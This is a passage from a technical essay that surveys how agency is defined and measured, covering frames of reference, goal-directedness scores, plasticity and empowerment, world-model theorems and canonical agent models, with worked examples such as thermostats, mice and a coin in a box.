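The conclusion is about every system, but the four supporting claims are narrower, so it doesn't follow from them even if all four are true. The claim about boundaries covers "nearly all agents", the claim about goals covers nearly all systems with inputs and outputs, and the claim about adaptation covers many of them. The claim about causes is only that suitable cases exist. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work, though they suggest some building blocks, such as representing a boundary as a cut in a graph.

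Some systems seem to get the same verdict in every reasonable frame. A system that fails one condition in every frame lacks agency in every frame, whatever happens with the other conditions. For example, a garden sprinkler that waters two beds in turn and has no sensor isn't adaptive on any standard that requires outputs to depend on inputs, because nothing it observes affects what it does. Someone could place its clock outside the boundary and treat the ticks as inputs, but they would then be judging the valve rather than the sprinkler. Kenton and colleagues say that their method reliably classifies humans as agents, because people usually change what they do when they learn that the consequences have changed. A model that left out every consequence of a person's actions could hide this, but it would be a poor model of a person.

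Abel and colleagues could reply that a measurement can require a frame even if every frame gives the same result. Speed is relative, yet all observers in uniform motion measure the same speed for light in a vacuum. On this reading, the sprinkler example doesn't refute the claim, because somebody still has to choose a standard of adaptation before applying it. But the claim is then much less surprising, because it means only that people have to decide what they mean by a boundary, a cause, a goal and adaptation before using the words.

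### Rules for moving between frames

Nobody has a rule for converting the repairer's verdict into the designer's, as there is for converting speeds between observers. If a passenger walks forward at 5 kilometres per hour on a train moving at 100, an observer seated on the train measures a speed of 5, one on the platform measures 105, and each can calculate the other's measurement. The rule is more complicated at speeds close to that of light, but one still exists.

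One substitute is to fix the choices in advance. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent relative to several explicit choices, including what counts as outside the system, which large-scale patterns count as objects, how far ahead to look and what policy keeps the object in existence. It argues that this doesn't make agency "an arbitrary observer effect", because the choices are part of specifying the level of description under study. It compares systems only under the same choices. This makes comparisons fair, but it doesn't determine which choices to make or how to translate a result from one set of choices to another.

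Jørgensen and colleagues come closer to a conversion rule, at least for models that differ in detail. They examine actor-critic programs, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic learns to predict the reward for each action, and the actor picks actions that the critic rates highly. In a detailed model, the two are separate agents. The critic's goal is accurate predictions, the actor's goal is high ratings from the critic, and neither directly maximizes the reward. A simpler model that leaves out the critic has one agent, which does maximize the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that Kenton and colleagues accepted both models as accurate but gave no argument for the simpler one.

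The missing argument uses *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully represents a detailed one. Roughly, the simple model must preserve the causal relationships when it combines or omits variables. Descriptions of the same system as one agent and as two agents can then both be correct, and the theory explains how they are related. Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that simplifying a model in this way can't produce non-trivial agency where there was none before. The simplification may merge agents, but it should not create one from parts that never respond to anything.

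Unlike the rule for trains, this one works in only one direction, because nobody can recover the critic from a model that leaves it out. It also doesn't translate between different standards for goals or adaptation, and the repairer and the designer disagree about those standards.

### Choosing the most useful description

Some frames can be better than others even without a conversion rule. In an interview on the podcast TalkRL, Abel said that some frames support "more or less valid conclusions" than others, and he hoped researchers would find principles for choosing among them. One candidate was minimum description length, which favours the shortest description of the data. When the host asked whether evolution is an agent, Abel suspected that most people would say no, and suggested that good principles might lead to the same answer. Checking principles against intuitions works only where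 people's intuitions agree, and they are least likely to agree about borderline cases such as thermostats.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a different principle, which is to judge a description by its usefulness. He distinguished three ways of predicting a system's behavior. The *physical stance* uses its physical properties, the *design stance* uses what its parts are designed to do, and the *intentional stance* treats it as having beliefs and desires. Few people could predict a chess program's next move from the voltages in its chips, but anyone who knows the game can predict that it will try to avoid checkmate, so treating the program as an agent is useful. Abel and colleagues suggest making this principle a rule for choosing frames by their predictive or explanatory power.

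Dennett's principle reduces the arbitrariness, because a prediction succeeds or fails regardless of what the observer wants. But how useful a description is depends on what the observer knows and wants to find out. The idea that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees helps a tenant predict whether the heating will come on tonight, but it adds nothing for the repairer, who has the wiring diagram. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict even the chess program from its voltages and would never need the intentional stance.

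A rule based only on observed behaviour can also misclassify simple systems. Kenton and colleagues criticize an earlier proposal that a system is an agent if describing its behaviour in terms of a goal compresses it. The rock in the pipe would pass, since "it blocks the water" describes everything it does. A system that makes a single yes-or-no choice might fail, because its behaviour is already too short to compress. Both objections are also relevant to Abel's suggestion of minimum description length. Experiments that change the consequences of an action avoid both problems, because even a one-choice system can change its choice in response, while the rock cannot.

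### Agency as a social relation

Sociologists and anthropologists have reached a related conclusion for different reasons. In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is a status people give to one another, and sometimes to things, when they hold them accountable, rather than a property of an AI model. On this view, asking how much agency a model has makes no sense, and researchers should instead study when people start treating it as an agent.

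Timaite and Castelle use a framework by the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, which has two dimensions. *Flexibility* covers control over one's behaviour and the ability to design it for a purpose and to anticipate how others will react. *Accountability* covers being open to praise and blame, and having a right or duty to act in a certain way. Timaite and Castelle apply the framework to six well-known definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research, which they chose as typical examples and not as a random sample. All six include control and purposeful behaviour. Only one, by the multi-agent researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi, includes any accountability: an obligation to return favours.

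They also have a political concern, which is that companies may be able to shift the blame for failures onto their products if the public comes to see AI models as agents. They prefer something like a licence, which a society can grant for a limited purpose and withdraw. California, for example, has granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars.

In Abel and colleagues' account, an analyst picks a frame, and any two analysts with the same frame should reach the same verdict on whether a system is an agent. Timaite and Castelle instead base the verdict on how people actually treat the system. They write that language models are agents, but only for the researchers who already ascribe intentions such as deception to them. A thermostat would generally not be an agent on their account, because tenants in a cold flat complain to the landlord.

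The relational view explains practices of blame and licensing that a causal test doesn't address. As a complete theory of agency, though, it has trouble accounting for mistakes. People can be wrong about whether a machine will respond to new circumstances, and an engineer needs to know whether it will, however people treat it. Enfield and Kockelman's framework allows for this, because flexibility concerns what a system, or a combination of people and machines, can do. Holding the machine accountable doesn't establish that ability, so someone still has to test for it.

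## Measures and predictive models of agents, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers proposed a score for how strongly behaviour points to a goal, a pair of measures of the influence between agent and environment, a theorem about what competent agents must encode, and a standard model of any agent's behaviour. All four describe some aspect of the agent itself mathematically, as *Three Dogmas* had called for, but they differ on how much agency, if any, rocks, sprinklers and thermostats have.

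### Goals as predictions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott and colleagues, quantifies Dennett's intentional stance. Under its measure, a system is goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that assuming the system pursues that utility helps predict its actions.

The system doesn't have to be good at pursuing the goal. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves exactly that average. These policies form a scale of competence, from reliable failure through pure chance to reliable success. If $\Pi_U$ is the set of these policies, the score of a policy $\pi$ is

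$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \Big(\log \pi'(D \mid x_D) - \log \tfrac{1}{k_D}\Big)\right],$$

where $D$ runs over the system's decisions, $x_D$ is the information available for that decision and $k_D$ is the number of options. The first logarithm is high when $\pi'$ gives a high probability to what the system actually does. The second subtracts what random guessing would earn.

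Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The most random policy with the same average utility also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. When this policy is used to predict the mouse's choice, the average log-probability is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$, compared with $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$ for random guessing, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. So does a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative in such cases.

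This score solves the problem that every policy is optimal under a zero reward. If the utility is constant, the most random policy is uniform guessing, so every system scores 0. A system also scores 0 for any utility that it can't affect. If nobody knows the utility, a researcher can take the highest score over a set of candidate utilities.

The experiments used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid on which an agent must get from one top corner to the other. The squares between them are a cliff, and 30% of the time wind pushes the agent an extra square towards it. The agent's score fell towards zero as it took more of its steps at random. When the researchers widened the goal from one square to as many as four, the best policy's score for the actual reward also fell, because many policies achieve an easy goal, so achieving it is weak evidence of pursuing it. The highest score over all candidate utilities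 stayed high, because the agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares and a narrower utility predicted this behaviour well.

The score therefore measures the evidence for a goal in the observed behaviour. The maximum score is 0.69 for one binary decision and 69 for a hundred, so scores from tasks of different lengths are hard to compare. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the grid.

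A thermostat can score as high on this test as the perfect mouse. Suppose that on a winter's day it reads "cold" or "warm" with equal probability, and the utility is +1 if the room's temperature then moves towards 20 degrees and −1 if it moves away. The thermostat always switches correctly, so it scores 0.69. The score depends on the chosen utility, and every deterministic system gets the maximum score for some utility defined over its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to score a language model on the text it produces. A low score is also inconclusive, because the system may be pursuing a goal that the test did not include.

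### Plasticity and empowerment

The next two measures, *empowerment* and *plasticity*, are defined without reference to goals. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) traces empowerment back to Klyubin and others, who in 2005 defined it as the most information that a sequence of actions, planned in advance, could pass on to a later state of the world. In 2011 Capdepuy revised the definition to let the agent react to observations as it acts. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) extended the definition to any stretch of time and added plasticity, its counterpart, which measures the influence of observations on actions.

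Both use entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it can't show which thing influences which. *Directed information*, which James Massey introduced in 1990, can. At each step, it measures how much one sequence so far reveals about the next element of another, beyond what the other sequence's own past reveals:

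$$\mathbb{I}(X_{1:n} \to Y_{1:n}) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \Big[ H(Y_k \mid Y_{<k}) - H(Y_k \mid Y_{<k},\, X_{\le k}) \Big].$$

Here $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the entropy that $Y$ still has once $Z$ is known, and the subscripts $<k$ and $\le k$ mean everything before step $k$ and everything up to and including it. The formula requires two sequences of equal length that start at the beginning of time. Abel and colleagues generalize it to any window $a$ to $b$ of one sequence and any window $c$ to $d$ of the other:

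$$\mathbb{I}(X_{a:b} \to Y_{c:d}) = \sum_{k=\max(a,c)}^{d} \Big[ H(Y_k \mid Y_{<k},\, X_{<a}) - H(Y_k \mid Y_{<k},\, X_{\le \min(b,k)}) \Big].$$

Including $X_{<a}$ in the first term removes influences that began before the window. An agent's plasticity in an environment is the generalized directed information from its observations to its actions, and its empowerment is the same quantity from its actions to its observations. Versions for potential influence take the largest plasticity over a set of environments or the largest empowerment over a set of agents.

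Two cases with fair bits show the extremes. At each step the agent acts and then the environment responds.

| Agent | Environment | Plasticity per step | Empowerment per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the last observation | Tosses a fair coin | 1 bit | 0 |
| Tosses a fair coin | Copies the latest action | 0 | 1 bit |

In the first row, the agent's earlier actions don't help to predict its next one, so the next action has an entropy of 1 bit. From the second step on, when there is something to copy, the last observation removes all of that uncertainty, so plasticity is 1 bit. The actions don't help to predict the next coin toss, so empowerment is 0. In the second row, the roles of agent and environment are reversed.

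The symmetry is general because swapping the actions and observations turns any agent function into an environment and any environment into an agent function. The formula for the agent's plasticity is therefore also the formula for the environment's empowerment, and vice versa. If Alice and Bob play poker, for example, Alice's actions are Bob's observations, so Alice's empowerment is Bob's plasticity.

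Abel and colleagues also prove that plasticity and empowerment limit each other. Over the same window of $\ell_A$ actions and $\ell_O$ observations, the two add up to the mutual information between the actions and the observations, given what came before. That can't exceed the entropy of either sequence, so

$$\text{empowerment} + \text{plasticity} \le \min\{\ell_A \log |\mathcal{A}|,\; \ell_O \log |\mathcal{O}|\}.$$

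The printed bound counts one step too few, because the windows include both endpoints. With one bit each way per step, the limit is 1 bit per step, and both rows of the table reach it. The paper illustrates the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and coin tosses determine the light, so the mouse has the most to learn. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely. The limit applies only when the windows match, so an agent can be plastic at one time and empowered at another.

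The paper speculates that an input-output system is an agent if and only if both quantities are above zero. This excludes a rock, whose surface responds to the sun but doesn't affect it. It also excludes a garden sprinkler without a sensor, because a system whose actions depend only on the time has no plasticity.

Abel and colleagues point out that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, because its actions determine what it will observe. Likewise, a deterministic agent has zero empowerment. A deterministic thermostat therefore isn't an agent, but one with a loose switch that fails at random can be, because the failures affect the room. The same applies to a deterministic chess program. Using potential empowerment, the maximum empowerment over a set of agents, could avoid this, but it measures what the heater could do under other controllers, and someone has to choose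 the set.

The mirror result also means that the environment meets the criterion whenever the agent does. That is right for poker, but it makes the room an agent whenever the thermostat is one. The criterion identifies pairs of systems that influence each other but does not determine which of the two is the agent.

Plasticity in this sense isn't the same as learning either, because the copying agent has maximum plasticity but never changes its rule. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring how much observations influence the agent's memory, or its choice of policy from an agent basis. On the second measure, the copying agent would score zero if its rule were in the basis and it always chose that rule.

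### The model inside a competent agent

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at enough goals must have an internal model of the world. For such agents, this refutes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal one.

Their agent is a policy that receives a goal as well as a history. A simple goal is to reach certain states, or take certain actions in them, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be put in sequence or joined by "or". A repair robot might have to carry out a series of steps on a machine, or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent counts as competent up to depth $n$, with failure rate $\delta$, if for every goal of that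 depth or less its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible chance.

The environment must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. Under these assumptions, the policy alone determines an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$, with

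$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} \qquad \text{for } n > 1.$$

For a transition with probability 0.5, the largest possible errors are:

| Depth of goals | $\delta = 0$ | $\delta = 0.5$ | $\delta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The entry of 0.71 is useless because no estimate of a probability can be that far from 0.5. But even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate reveals an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

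The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes, and a robot's goal is to push it ten times and have it open either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. A robot with no preference between the two pursues the likelier one. With $r = 6$, it pursues "more than six", which has a probability of 0.65. With $r = 7$, it switches to "at most seven", which has a probability of 0.62. An observer who sees the switch at seven can infer that the door opens on between about 65% and 74% of pushes, and more pushes narrow the range. Richens and colleagues construct the goals so that the agent's actions show which alternative it is pursuing, and prove that an imperfect agent still switches close enough to the correct value of $r$ for the method to work.

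The policy of an optimal agent that optimizes only for the next step provably gives no useful bound on the transition probabilities, so the theorem requires goals with several steps.

Real agents tend to do well at some goals and very badly at others, which violates the assumption of a single failure rate. To test this case, Richens and colleagues trained agents on random experience in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of the extraction method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

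A competent agent doesn't have to model every transition accurately. For a transition with a probability of one in a thousand, even perfect performance at depth 1,001 allows an error of 0.0014, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) starts from the fact that general agents don't perform equally well on all tasks. It builds a separate set of goals around each transition and uses the agent's performance on those goals to bound the error for that transition alone.

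The assumptions also exclude much of what makes continual learning hard, including actions that prevent an agent from returning to an earlier state and environments that change over time, which have no fixed probabilities to recover.

The theorem doesn't distinguish agents from other systems, because it assumes competence. It does clarify the distinction between model-based and model-free agents, which *Three Dogmas* found hard to define. A program with no explicit model can still have a policy that encodes one. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and that researchers might as well build models explicitly. The first conclusion holds if "model-free" means that the policy encodes no model. But as they acknowledge, the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the encoded model to plan, so it gives little guidance on which design learns faster.

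### A canonical model of the agent

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, come closest to what *Three Dogmas* asked for. They use computational mechanics, a method for finding the smallest model that predicts a process's future as well as its whole past does, and apply it to agents as others had already applied it to environments.

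Two histories $h$ and $h'$ are equivalent for the agent if they lead to the same probabilities for all future actions, whatever observations come next:

$$h \sim h' \iff \Pr(A_{t+1:} \mid O_{t:},\, h) = \Pr(A_{t+1:} \mid O_{t:},\, h').$$

Each class of equivalent histories becomes one state. The current state, the new observation and the agent's response determine the next state. The resulting *canonical agent model* is unique, and no other model that predicts as well in this way has fewer states.

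The thermostat with an irrelevant counter had 2,000 internal states, but its canonical model has two, one for histories in which the last reading other than "mild" was "cold" and one for the rest. A thermostat that heats whenever cold readings have outnumbered warm ones needs infinitely many states, while a rock whose surface temperature depends only on the current sunlight needs one.

Grouping histories that lead to the same predictions of future observations, for every possible sequence of future actions, gives the canonical environment model. Grouping histories that lead to the same predictions of both actions and observations gives a joint model of the agent and environment running together. Baltieri and colleagues give an example in which the joint model isn't the largest, even though it covers both systems.

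A coin is hidden in a box. The action "toss" tosses it again and "hold" leaves it alone. After each action, a sensor reports heads or tails and is wrong 10% of the time. If the sensor reports heads after a toss and after each of two holds, the probability that the coin shows heads rises from 0.9 to 0.988 and then to 0.9986. The probability that the next reading will be heads if the agent holds again rises from 0.82 to 0.890 and then to 0.899. Both probabilities keep rising however long the run of heads continues, so a model that covers every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states.

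Now let a simple controller operate the box. It tosses in mode $\alpha$ and then holds in mode $\beta$. If the reading after that hold is heads, it holds once more in mode $\gamma$. Otherwise it goes back to $\alpha$ at once. The canonical agent model has three states, one for each mode. The joint model has five:

| Mode | Probability that the coin shows heads | Next action | Chance that the next reading is heads |
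|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | irrelevant | toss | 0.5 |
| $\beta$ | 0.9 | hold | 0.82 |
| $\beta$ | 0.1 | hold | 0.18 |
| $\gamma$ | 0.988 | hold | 0.89 |
| $\gamma$ | 0.5 | hold | 0.5 |

The controller never holds more than twice in a row, so most of the environment's states never matter. Baltieri and colleagues therefore also define an environment model restricted to actions that the controller might actually take, with one extra state for all other actions. They prove that this model has at most one more state than the joint model. In this example it has six. A model trained on records of this controller might be small and accurate but unable to predict what happens if a person holds the coin five times.

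The construction assumes that the process has no first step and that its rules don't change over time, so it would need further work to cover a program that starts with an empty memory and learns from there. The paper's theorems are about how the models relate to one another, and none is a result about agents comparable to the theorem that every finite discounted MDP has an optimal policy.

### Choices that come before the measurement

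The canonical agent model is a standard way to describe the agent, but it can also describe rocks and thermostats. It is therefore a much better response to the complaint that reinforcement learning lacks a model of the agent than to the question of which systems are agents.

The other three approaches can separate some systems from others only after someone has made certain choices. The goal-directedness score needs a target and, for a yes-or-no verdict, a threshold. Plasticity and empowerment need an interface and a window of time, and their potential versions also need a set of environments or agents. The world-model theorem needs a set of goals and a tolerable failure rate. These choices are similar to those in a frame of reference, but they are at least explicit, so two people who make the same choices should get the same number. An engineer often has good reasons for these choices,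 because the tasks and sensors are part of the design, but there may be no such reasons when the system is a bacterium.

### Goals and beliefs

In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) asks for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure whether an AI system has them. Levine presents two traditions as a starting point. In both, the agent has a model of how the world works and a belief, which is a probability distribution over the world's hidden state.

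Economists and game theorists treat the agent as a utility maximizer. It updates its belief exactly by Bayes's rule and picks the policy with the highest expected utility. Theoretical neuroscientists treat it as an active predictor, which settles for the best approximate belief within a manageable family. Its goal is a probability distribution $g$ over the observations it would like to receive. For a single step, it picks the policy with the lowest value of

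$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log g(x)\big] - \mathbb{I}(z; x),$$

where $x$ is the coming observation and $z$ the hidden state. The first term is low when the agent expects to get what it wants, and the second subtracts the information it expects to gain. Without the second term, the active predictor would just be maximizing the utility $\log g(x)$.

The information term can change the decision. Suppose a hiker in a hut has a goal distribution of 0.9 for feeling warm and 0.1 for feeling cold, and there is a 20% chance of a storm outside. Staying in is certain to be warm and reveals nothing, so it scores 0.15 bits. Opening the door feels cold only if there is a storm, so its first term is $0.8 \cdot 0.15 + 0.2 \cdot 3.32 \approx 0.79$. But opening the door also reveals 0.72 bits about the weather, which lowers its score to about 0.06. The active predictor prefers the lower score, so it opens the door.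 The utility maximizer stays in, because there is no later decision for the information to improve.

Both views assume that the agent has a goal and beliefs about the world, and describe how it uses them. Levine stresses that behaviour alone can't reveal both without further assumptions, because many combinations of goal and beliefs produce the same behaviour. If a drone sets a pizza down on a motorway, an observer who assumes that its map is correct would conclude that its goal is to leave pizzas there. One who assumes that its goal is to reach the customer would conclude that the map is wrong.

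The methods above avoid this problem by fixing one of the two. MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness in an environment whose workings they can test, and Richens and colleagues recover the workings of the environment from an agent whose goals they set. The theorem guarantees that the model extracted from a competent agent is roughly true, so it doesn't apply to the drone with the wrong map. Richens and colleagues show that their method can also recover an agent's mistaken model if the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model. To use the method on the drone, an observer would have to know the drone's goal and assume that it has a world-model.
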